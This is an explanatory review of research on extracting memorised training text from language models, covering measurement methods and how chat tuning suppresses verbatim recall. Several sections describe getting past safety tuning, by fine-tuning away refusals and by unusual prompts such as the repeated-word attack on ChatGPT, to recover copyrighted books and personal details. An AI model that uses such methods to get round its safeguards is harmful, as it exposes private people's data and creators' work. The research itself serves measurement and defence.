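# Training-data extraction from language models: the effects of weakened safety tuning and unusual prompts

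## What memorisation and extraction are, and what chat tuning changes

Training-data extraction means getting a language model to output passages from its training text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and memorise a small part closely enough to reproduce it word for word. Researchers first demonstrated extraction on base models, which only continue the text they receive. The chatbots most people use have had further training, called chat tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant. They reproduce their training text much less often, but several lines of evidence suggest that chat tuning hides the memorised text without erasing it.

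A chatbot that merely hides a memorised record still holds it, which matters a good deal to people whose details are in the training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered one individual's name, postal address, email address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Memorisation also matters for copyright. The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the GPT models had memorised its articles, and some courts have since drawn on computer-science research in similar cases. A safety tester who asks a finished chatbot ordinary questions and sees no copied text may have measured the chat tuning and learned little about what the underlying model has retained. A customer with permission to train the model further might then expose memorised text. Memorised test questions also make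 a model look more capable than it is.

### How a model stores and produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A model trained on fairy tales is likely to give "time" a high probability after "once upon a", an example used in *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). A program then picks a token, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while other methods draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

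The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Most of what the weights contain comes from pretraining, in which an algorithm goes through trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model could do this task perfectly by memorising which token follows every possible opening in the training text. Real models come nowhere near this and mostly learn general patterns, but the training objective does not distinguish between learning a language and memorising a page.

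The probability of a whole passage x₁ … xₙ after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁ … xₙ | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | p, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

These products shrink quickly. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces the full passage about once in 200 attempts; at 0.99 per token, it does so in about 60 per cent of them. A long exact copy therefore requires near-certainty at almost every token, which a model rarely has for distinctive prose unless it was trained on the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After the novel's line about Tom and Daisy being careless people, an early Llama model from Meta assigns a probability of 0.143 to the exact words that follow in the book, so roughly one sample in seven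 is a perfect copy. Greedy decoding produces the same words with one punctuation mark wrong.

### Memorisation without extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a specific piece of training text if its weights encode the text in a way that lets someone get an exact or nearly exact copy back out. Extraction is deliberately getting that copy out with a prompt. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody uses it.

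Some people doubt that the model contains a copy of the text. The economist Tyler Cowen, mocking the *Times* lawsuit, argued that you could find any newspaper article encoded in a toothpick if your way of measuring it were contrived enough. On this view, the copying is due to the prompt. The objection is reasonable for some demonstrations, because a chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection by running the same procedure on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen. When the prompt contains the answer, the model reproduces both equally often, so the test is not evidence of memorisation. But the model reproduces training text far more often when it has to supply a long passage itself, and the prompt cannot explain that difference.

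A model can also memorise a passage but almost never produce it. For Llama 3.1 70B, a larger and later Meta model, the same study finds evidence that the weights encode 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model would reliably produce only 12.3 per cent of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorised passages have a probability of around one in 10²¹ per attempt, which is too low for repeated querying to produce them in practice.

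Sometimes a model fails to reproduce memorised text only because of the prompt. GPT-2 continued the opening digits of π correctly for 25 digits, but when Carlini and colleagues put "pi is" in front, the same weights produced 799 correct digits. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found the same effect at scale in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33 per cent of their test passages exactly when given the 50 tokens that originally preceded each one, and 65 per cent when given 450. (They deliberately overrepresented repeated text, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.) Without changing the weights, developers can also check outputs against a database of protected works before the user sees them.

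### Why some text sticks

Language models do not retain a recoverable copy of most of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which many base models could complete roughly 1 per cent of their training text word for word when given about 50 tokens of the original.

Repetition is the best-established reason why a passage falls into that small share, and *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in the field. GPT-2's training text included a page that listed the same web links many times. Given the same short prompt, the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link on the researchers' list that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained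 on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same data with duplicates removed.

Text that recurs on the web, such as licence notices, is often also easy to predict, so these observations leave it unclear whether repetition itself causes memorisation. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch on data with book passages, invented biographies and test questions inserted at random, some of them once and some up to 256 times. Repetition did cause memorisation, but the effect depended on how frequent the text was relative to the whole corpus. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded from the finished model, while text that appeared only in the last quarter was easier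 to extract than text spread throughout. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the fading happens because other training examples push the weights in directions that conflict with the duplicated passage, so it takes many repeats to keep the passage memorised.

Larger models memorise more of their training text and need fewer repetitions to do so. In the model family that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2022, a tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model could complete. Better guessing does not explain the increase, because a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different text completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for the model trained on them.

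Training for more passes over the data has much the same effect as repeating documents within it, since every pass shows the model each document again. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes models that start to memorise and generalise less well once the repeats exceed a certain number. Stopping just short of that number would not necessarily prevent all memorisation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds some memorisation already present when learning is at its best, though the amount depends on the measure.

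A 2020 study of GPT-2 had already shown the same thing. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from the model, ranked them by statistical signs of memorisation and inspected 1,800. With help from OpenAI, which held the training data, they confirmed that 604 were copies. Many had thought GPT-2 memorised very little, because it predicted new text almost as well as its training text, even after about twelve passes through the data. Most of the copies were mundane text such as headlines, error logs and licences, but 46 were non-news samples that named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people. GPT-2 was a base model, and the researchers left open whether later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) might make a model "forget" some of what it had memorised.

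### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a base model treating a simple query as the start of a document. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. This tendency to continue text makes extraction easy to attempt, because the most likely continuation of a memorised article's first paragraph is its second.

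Chat tuning normally begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair requests with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. According to *WildTrace* (2026), they typically compute the training signal on the answer alone and use the request only as context. This stage therefore trains the model extensively to reply to the user's text but not to continue it.

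The model learns the chat format at the same stage. Special marker tokens show where the developer's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply each begin and end. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on one recent model, describes instruction tuning as the point at which the model learns these roles and markers. This affects extraction because the format calls for a reply to the user's text, not a continuation of it. If a user pastes in the opening of a news article, the chat software wraps it as a completed message and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

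Preference learning comes next. In the version OpenAI made standard with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a scoring model, although *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a variant that uses one to rank new pairs during training. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert regards preference learning as largely about style. Some safety tuning, the part of chat tuning that teaches a model to refuse or avoid certain outputs, also happens during preference learning.

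Chat tuning puts two obstacles in the way of extraction. The model no longer simply continues the user's text, and it may refuse to reproduce a source even when the request is clear. Developers intend these refusals. The rules in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* include respecting creators' rights and protecting people's privacy, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* notes that the examples for the rule on creators are song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article.

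Together the obstacles appear effective. When Nasr and colleagues tested the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, it seemed to have memorised almost nothing, although similar methods had extracted copied text from every open base model they tried. They suspected that chat tuning explained the difference. But a near-zero result has several possible explanations. The model might have declined to produce the text, replied to the prompt as a message instead of continuing it as a base model would, or forgotten the text. Wholesale forgetting seems unlikely. The Hubble models did forget passages they had stopped seeing, and chat tuning is also a period of training without most of the old text, but it is usually far shorter than the period over which those passages faded.

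### Two claims

Researchers have tried to get past these obstacles by weakening safety tuning and by using off-distribution prompts, which are unlike anything in the chat distribution (the range of requests and formats used in chat tuning). The claim that each method raises extraction needs its own evidence. The best-known off-distribution prompt, based on repeating a single word, made ChatGPT emit training text at 150 times its normal rate.

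Extraction after weakened safety tuning and extraction through unusual prompts may have quite different causes, so they are not necessarily both evidence that safety tuning is superficial. Fine-tuning a model to weaken its refusals changes its weights, and usually changes other behaviour too. For example, further training on novels also trains a model to write long stretches of literary prose, and that alone might make it reproduce memorised prose. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can reveal text memorised in earlier training but disputes how much one prominent study recovered. Even if everyone agreed that extraction rose after fine-tuning, it would still be unclear whether the cause was weaker refusals or other changes in the model's behaviour.

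An odd prompt changes no weights, and it may contain no request that a model would refuse. If it extracts training data, one explanation is that chat tuning never covered such inputs, so the model goes back to continuing text as the base model does. Another is that long repetition disturbs the network in a way unrelated to chat tuning, in which case base models should show the same rise in extraction.

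A chat model might stop refusing requests altogether and still answer a request for the first chapter of a novel with a summary, because it has learned to summarise in response to such requests. Weakening its safety tuning would then not have helped the user extract the chapter, even though the model could still have it memorised.

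## How extraction is measured

Researchers can test for memorised text by giving a model the opening of a passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it supplies the rest. They can also collect a large amount of the model's output and search it for copies of any training text. The two methods often give different results for the same model.

### Completing known text and searching the output

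The standard test prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, then has it generate the next 50 by greedy decoding. If the output exactly matches the rest of the passage, the passage counts as discoverably memorised. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), this is the most common procedure both in research and in developers' reports on new models. The test requires access to the training text and a model that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots mostly don't do this, so Ahmed and colleagues consider the test generally ineffective on them, even for text they have memorised.

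Searching a model's output for training text is closer to what an outsider could do. Nasr and colleagues call training text extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can make the model produce it. They prompted nine open base models with short random snippets of Wikipedia until each had generated a billion tokens, then looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. Such runs made up 0.16 to 1.44 per cent of the generated tokens, depending on the model.

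This was far more than anyone had extracted before. The 604 copies found in the 2020 study of GPT-2 came to about 0.00001 per cent of the model's training data, far below the 1 per cent or so that base models could complete from the real openings. Nasr and colleagues found that this gap arose mostly because earlier researchers had failed to recognise most of the copies they got, rather than because outsiders' prompts worked badly. The 2020 team had checked candidates by hand with Google searches, and much the same prompting method yielded far more confirmed copies when a computer did the checking.

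The share of output that is copied can still be misleading. A model that printed the same software licence thousands of times would score highly while revealing almost none of its training data, so Nasr and colleagues also counted distinct copied sequences of 50 tokens. That count depends heavily on how much text the model generates. The small model Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct copies than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but its new copies became rarer sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it. GPT-Neo produced about 590,000 distinct copied sequences in its first billion tokens and more than 30 million when the researchers generated 500 times as much text. Extrapolating statistically from the first billion tokens, they had predicted only 3.6 million.

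### Recognising a copy when the training data are secret

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to search for a model's outputs in other text. Nasr and colleagues combined four large public training corpora into a 9-terabyte collection, mostly web pages, with some code, scientific papers and reference text. Scanning all of it for every output would have been too slow, so they built a suffix array, an index of every starting position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Any phrase in the collection is the beginning of some entry, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving the list. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took one large machine three weeks.

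A long match in this corpus is good evidence that the model copied the text from its training data. Text without a match may also be memorised, because the model may have learned it from a book or a private dataset that the corpus doesn't include. The number of matches is therefore a lower bound on the number of memorised passages in the output. The undercount is probably smaller than the gaps in the corpus suggest, since text that is repeated across the web is more likely both to be memorised and to appear in the corpus.

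The size of the shortfall can vary between models, which complicates comparisons. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many distinct copied sequences as Falcon 7B, a model of similar size and accuracy. Some of that difference could arise because the corpus resembles Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's. Nasr and colleagues doubted that this could explain so large a gap, and the corpus includes part of Falcon's training data, which should have raised Falcon's count relative to Mistral's.

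Researchers also need to rule out coincidental matches. To choose a minimum match length, Nasr and colleagues searched news articles written after the largest corpora were assembled for accidental overlaps with them. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens. They set the minimum at twice that, 50 tokens or roughly 38 words, and excluded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers.

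Shorter matches are much less reliable evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the continuation was only 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.5 per cent of the training passages exactly. It also completed about 1.8 per cent of the later passages, which it could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was good prediction. With 50-token continuations, it completed 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, which turned out not to be new text.

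Even a long match proves little about memorisation if the prompt itself led the model to the text. One proposed test searches for an artificial prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and counts a prompt shorter than the sentence as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of this test on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. They conclude that researchers should claim memorisation only for passages that score higher than comparable unseen text under the same procedure.

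### How far the two tests agree

GPT-Neo 6B is a good model for comparing the tests, because its training data are public and researchers had already run the completion test on it. Nasr and colleagues checked which of the same sequences turned up when they sampled from the model:

| | Completed from the real opening | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Found by sampling | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found by sampling | 3,211 | 11,019 |

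The completion test found 5,010 memorised sequences, or 30 per cent of those tested. This percentage can't be applied to the training data as a whole, because the sequences came from the 2022 study that deliberately overrepresented repeated text. Sampling found only 36 per cent of those 5,010, even though the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. Failing to find a passage by sampling is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

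More surprisingly, the completion test missed 618 sequences that sampling found, a quarter of sampling's total. Researchers often treat the test as an upper limit on what an outsider could extract, since it uses the real opening of each passage. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses, but they still call the test a reasonably tight guide to what an attacker could recover. This seems generous when nearly two thirds of the sequences it identified never appeared in the samples, though more sampling would have narrowed the gap.

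### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding generates only one output for each prompt, and a single wrong token can stop it from reproducing a passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the model Pythia 12B reproduced correctly for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining correct token first. The standard test records a failure for this passage, even though the model produces all of it 16.2 per cent of the time with ordinary random sampling.

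Hayes and colleagues measure the probability that a model generates a given passage. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, a 50-token passage appears in about 36 per cent of samples, compared with about 0.5 per cent at 0.90 per token. The standard test uses greedy decoding, which reproduces both passages perfectly because the correct token is the most probable one at every step, so the test cannot distinguish them.

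A passage that appears in 0.5 per cent of samples is still within easy reach of a patient user. If *q* is the probability of getting the passage in one sample, the probability of getting it at least once in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that a single sample reproduces the passage, is 0.5 per cent, 100 samples give about a 40 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and about 580 samples give a 95 per cent chance. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't say how many attempts should count as too many. A developer might not mind a stock phrase appearing every few samples, but a phone number is different because someone who gets several candidate numbers can try them all.

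Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will generate a passage without drawing samples. They feed the model the full passage and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each correct token, which takes a single pass through the model. When Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with 1,000 real samples for each of 250 passages, the results matched.

Measures based on probability need a cut-off. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating it is at least 0.1 per cent, or one sample in 1,000. This is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. The correct token must be the model's first choice at at least 41 of the 50 steps.

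A model may still have memorised passages well below that cut-off, but they are too improbable to turn up in practice. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and if a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. A passage can meet either this definition or the 2023 one without meeting both, because theirs concerns the number of attempts and the 2023 one concerns what the attacker knows.

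The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, which companies usually don't provide for their chatbots. For those systems, researchers generally have to go back to collecting outputs and checking them for copies of training data.

### Copies with small differences

A page of a novel with one comma changed is still a copy for most purposes, but it fails an exact-match test. Near-verbatim measures allow a few differences. The Hamming distance between two passages is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a model adds one token at the start of a 50-token passage, every later token shifts by one and the last is cut off, so the Hamming distance may be close to 50. The Levenshtein distance is only two, for one insertion at the start and one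 deletion at the end.

Checking whether one greedy output is close enough to the original is easy, but calculating the total probability of all the close copies is much harder. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating the total by sampling can take around 100,000 samples per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) does it with about as much computation as 20 samples. The method follows only the most probable continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end within five edits of the original. The result is again a lower bound, because the search misses any close copies it dropped along the way.

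The standard test counted 0.61 per cent of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data as memorised. Allowing five edits raised the rate to 1.62 per cent, and using probabilities with exact matching gave 1.42 per cent. Using probabilities and allowing five edits gave 2.57 per cent, more than four times the standard figure. The looser criteria seem to have counted few coincidental matches, because the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages written after the model's training.

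The difference can be even larger for a single passage. The early Llama model reproduces the line about careless people from *The Great Gatsby* exactly in one sample out of seven, but it produces an exact or nearly exact copy at least 72 per cent of the time. For Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of the novel that counted as extractable only when they allowed small differences. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, which can happen because their sampling method considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and may exclude the original token. The changes were often trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the researchers' copy had none, and close copies of that passage had a total probability of 0.78.

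The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages, so exact matching understates memorisation more for larger models. It could also distort a comparison of the same model before and after chat tuning. If the tuning changed only how the model punctuates, an exact-match test might make it look as if the model had forgotten passages it could still reproduce almost word for word.

### Measuring whole books

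Fifty tokens is only a sentence or two, but people who ask about copyright usually want to know how much of a particular book a model can reproduce. For open models, Cooper and colleagues slide the 100-token test along the book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculate the share of the book's characters that lies in at least one extracted passage. The figures for *The Da Vinci Code* in the previous section use this measure.

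Extraction from closed chatbots has to be measured differently, and two groups published measures for it in 2026. Ahmed and colleagues use near-verbatim recall (nv-recall). They give the chatbot a short passage from the opening of a book, repeatedly ask it to continue, and compare the combined output with the original. A program finds runs of matching words that appear in the same order in both texts and joins runs separated by no more than two words. It discards runs shorter than 20 words, joins the remaining ones across gaps of up to ten words, and then discards any shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

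This measure is deliberately cautious. It doesn't count the words in the gaps, and it can miss passages the chatbot produces out of order. But Ahmed and colleagues mostly report the run that extracted the most text from each book, so their scores show what is possible rather than averages.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use a much looser measure called book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5. They divide a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, have a language model summarise each one, and ask the model under test 100 times to turn each summary back into prose. Every run of five or more words that matches any part of the book counts as covered, unless those words were already in the prompt. The score is the share of the book's words covered by at least one output. Together, the outputs are about 100 times as long as the book.

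Cooper argues that this procedure is invalid. Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37, and a phrase that short may just be common English. The summaries may also reveal too much. Given a summary in which Frodo and his companion Sam decided late one night to go down to the marsh, a capable model could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised anything. The program would count this sentence as a match because it removes only runs of five words that appear unbroken in the prompt.

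In the current version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that two unrelated books score 0.9 per cent on average when compared with each other, and that a book scores 11.1 per cent when compared with outputs written for a different book. Scores in the main experiments average between 35 and 49 per cent, so chance overlap between unrelated texts cannot account for most of them. The outputs in the second comparison came from summaries of the wrong book, so they cannot show how much of a book's wording a summary of that book reveals. To measure that, the researchers would need to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. They do show that summaries with more of the original wording did not lead to longer copied passages, but that result is weak evidence about the short matches that make up most of the score.

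In the experiments where the model was fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, runs of five to nine words accounted for 77 per cent of the covered words, and runs of at least 50 words for under 6 per cent. Some books were exceptions. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 92 per cent coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and runs of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of the book. The long runs are strong evidence of memorisation, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. The coverage percentage alone doesn't show whether a book's matches are mostly long runs, as in *Coraline*, or mostly short phrases.

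### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Measure | What the model receives | What counts as a copy | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard completion test | 50 tokens of the passage | The next 50 tokens, exactly | Passages tested |
| Sampling and searching | Prompts chosen without access to the training data | An exact run of at least 50 tokens | Tokens generated |
| Sliding-window coverage | 50 tokens from each point in the book | The next 50 tokens, with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent | Characters in the book |
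| nv-recall | A short opening, then requests to continue | Near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in order | Words in the book |
| bmc@5 | A summary of each excerpt | Runs of at least five words, pooled over 100 outputs per excerpt | Words in the book |

Results for the same model, GPT-Neo 6B, vary widely with the choice of measure. It completed 30 per cent of the sequences in the comparison above, and sampling eventually produced 14.5 per cent of the same sequences, but only 0.22 per cent of the tokens it generated belonged to copied passages.

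The book measures can produce opposite results for the same output, even though their denominators are the same or nearly so. If a chatbot printed an entire novel in verbatim pieces of 90 words, with a paragraph of its own between each piece and the next, its bmc@5 would be 100 per cent but its nv-recall would be zero, because no piece reaches 100 words and the gaps are too wide for the pieces to be joined.

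No formula converts one measure of extraction into another, because the result depends on how the matching text is distributed as well as how much there is. To learn how chat tuning affects extraction, researchers need to apply the same measure to the same model before and after tuning, with the same passages and number of attempts.

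## The same open model before and after chat tuning

Some developers publish both a base model and the assistant they built from it, so researchers can test both on the same passages. They can then fine-tune the assistant and test it again. If the model stops reproducing a passage after chat tuning but reproduces it again after fine-tuning on other material, the passage must have stayed in the weights. Two research groups have run all three stages on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. A third group measured the smallest version at successive steps of chat tuning.

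### What the base models hold

Chat tuning can only hide text that the base model has memorised, and base models memorise very little of most books. In their 2025 study of copyrighted books, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 titles on 14 open models that continue text. They drew half the titles at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked the other half by hand, and these included bestsellers, obscure works and books by authors who were suing Meta. Even in the largest Llama models, most of the 200 books had a sliding-window coverage below 2 per cent. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, stayed below 0.4 per cent in every model.

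Llama 3.1 70B memorised more than any other model in the study, but unevenly. It could complete only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 per cent, and it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. About 43 per cent of the *Harry Potter* book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Other developers' models of similar size had memorised far less of the same books. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, but about 4 per cent in a DeepSeek model and 6 per cent in an Alibaba model.

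These figures also depend on how much of the book the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts did not have the same effect on a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage of that novel had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, so the longer prompts were helping the model reproduce memorised text from *Beloved* rather than infer it from context.

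Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract a whole book in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the first line of *Harry Potter* and had it keep extending its own output. The only other text they supplied was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested, but it suggests how much text a chat-tuned version of the same model might still contain without revealing it.

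### Nine books in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly public-domain works. They went through each book 30 tokens at a time, giving the model the preceding 500 tokens and comparing its next 30 with the original. Their main score was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two passages share divided by the number that appear in either, and they reported the median for each book. The score ignores word order, and 30 tokens is less than the usual minimum of 50, so a middling score does not prove the model copied anything.

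Four of the books gave a baseline for scores without memorisation. Project Gutenberg added two of them after December 2023, when the model's training data end, and the other two had almost no ratings on Goodreads. All four scored below 0.2 in the base model. The other five scored above 0.4, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored the maximum of 1, meaning the model produced exactly the right set of tokens for at least half of its passages.

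In the chat-tuned version, the scores of all nine books fell almost to noise. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned this version on passages from 43 other Gutenberg books, arranged so that the user supplies a passage and the assistant continues it. After 500 examples, the five books that the base model had memorised were clearly recoverable again, and *Alice* scored around 0.9. The other four did not improve, even after 1,000 examples.

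Fine-tuning the chat model on old books improved its scores on the five books that the base model knew, but not on the four that it did not know. If the training had simply made the model better at imitating old prose, those four should have improved too. Ma and colleagues also gave the base model the same fine-tuning, and its scores hardly changed; if anything, they got slightly worse at first. The training helped only where chat tuning had suppressed something, which is strong evidence that the chat-tuned weights still contained the five books.

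The two late additions to Project Gutenberg are an imperfect control, because an old book may have been online elsewhere for years. But earlier exposure would have made them look memorised, and they did not look memorised in the passage test. The only odd result came from a separate test, where the models had to continue a whole book from its first 500 tokens and the chat-tuned version scored higher on these two books than the base model. Ma and colleagues suggest that chat tuning may have brought out newer material. A simpler explanation is that base models often start repeating themselves when they extend their own output for that long, which would make the output less similar to any book.

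The size of the fall after chat tuning is harder to interpret because both the weights and the form of the prompt changed. The base model received the book's text on its own, while the chat-tuned version received it inside the chat format. The fine-tuned version also received its prompts in the chat format and still recalled the books, so the format does not block recall once a model has learned to continue a pasted passage. Ma and colleagues conclude that chat tuning mainly changes how the model interacts with users and has little effect on what it has memorised.

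They then tested the fine-tuned version on 32 books. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Alice* 0.91, but the third-highest score, for *Romeo and Juliet*, was only 0.76. Books with more Goodreads ratings generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.5. The number of ratings is a rough guide to how many copies of a book exist online, and can be badly wrong. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had only 344 ratings, yet it was one of the five books extracted in the first test, perhaps because religious websites reproduce it.

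### Llama 3.1 405B

Liu and colleagues tested the largest Llama 3.1 model at the same three stages, using their bmc@5 measure. The base model scored as high as 92.0 per cent, and its output covered as many as 2,680 consecutive words of a book. After chat tuning, the scores ranged from 10.5 to 24.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model to expand summaries of passages from Haruki Murakami's novels into full prose, and its scores on books by other authors rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Scores on two French novels followed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

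The measure's weaknesses matter most for the chat-tuned stage. A chat model that scores 10.5 per cent may be reproducing no memorised text, since books averaged 11.1 per cent even when compared with output written for other books. A score of 24.5 per cent is well above that level, but the summaries in the prompts may have supplied some of the matching phrases. Chance and wording from the prompts are much less plausible explanations for the base model's results, particularly the stretch of 2,680 words.

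Some of the rise after fine-tuning may come from practice at the task. Cooper points to a control experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on machine-written stories. Its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent because it produced more short matches, while its longest run of copied words stayed at 18. In Llama, every book's score rose by at least 25 percentage points, about twice the rise in that control, so practice probably doesn't account for all of it.

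The two experiments support each other because their methods differ so much. Ma and colleagues trained the model to continue a passage and gave it 500 tokens of the book each time. Liu and colleagues trained it to write from a summary, so the prompts contained at most scattered phrases from the original. If only one method had worked, the recovery might have been a by-product of its prompt or score. But neither experiment shows what had been suppressing the text.

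### Refusal or a change of task?

Testing a model after each step of chat tuning can help to show whether it refuses to continue a passage, replies to it as a message or has forgotten it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing this in *ParaPO*. They mainly study a method for training models to prefer paraphrases to memorised text, but as a baseline they also measured the effect of ordinary chat tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Tulu 3, an open recipe for chat tuning, and tested the model once after supervised tuning and again after both preference learning and reinforcement learning.

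| Percentage copied | Base model | After supervised tuning | After all chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 33.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Book passages | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Stories | 17.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 |
| Poems | 12.4 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Speeches | 22.3 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Openings requested by title | 26.5 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

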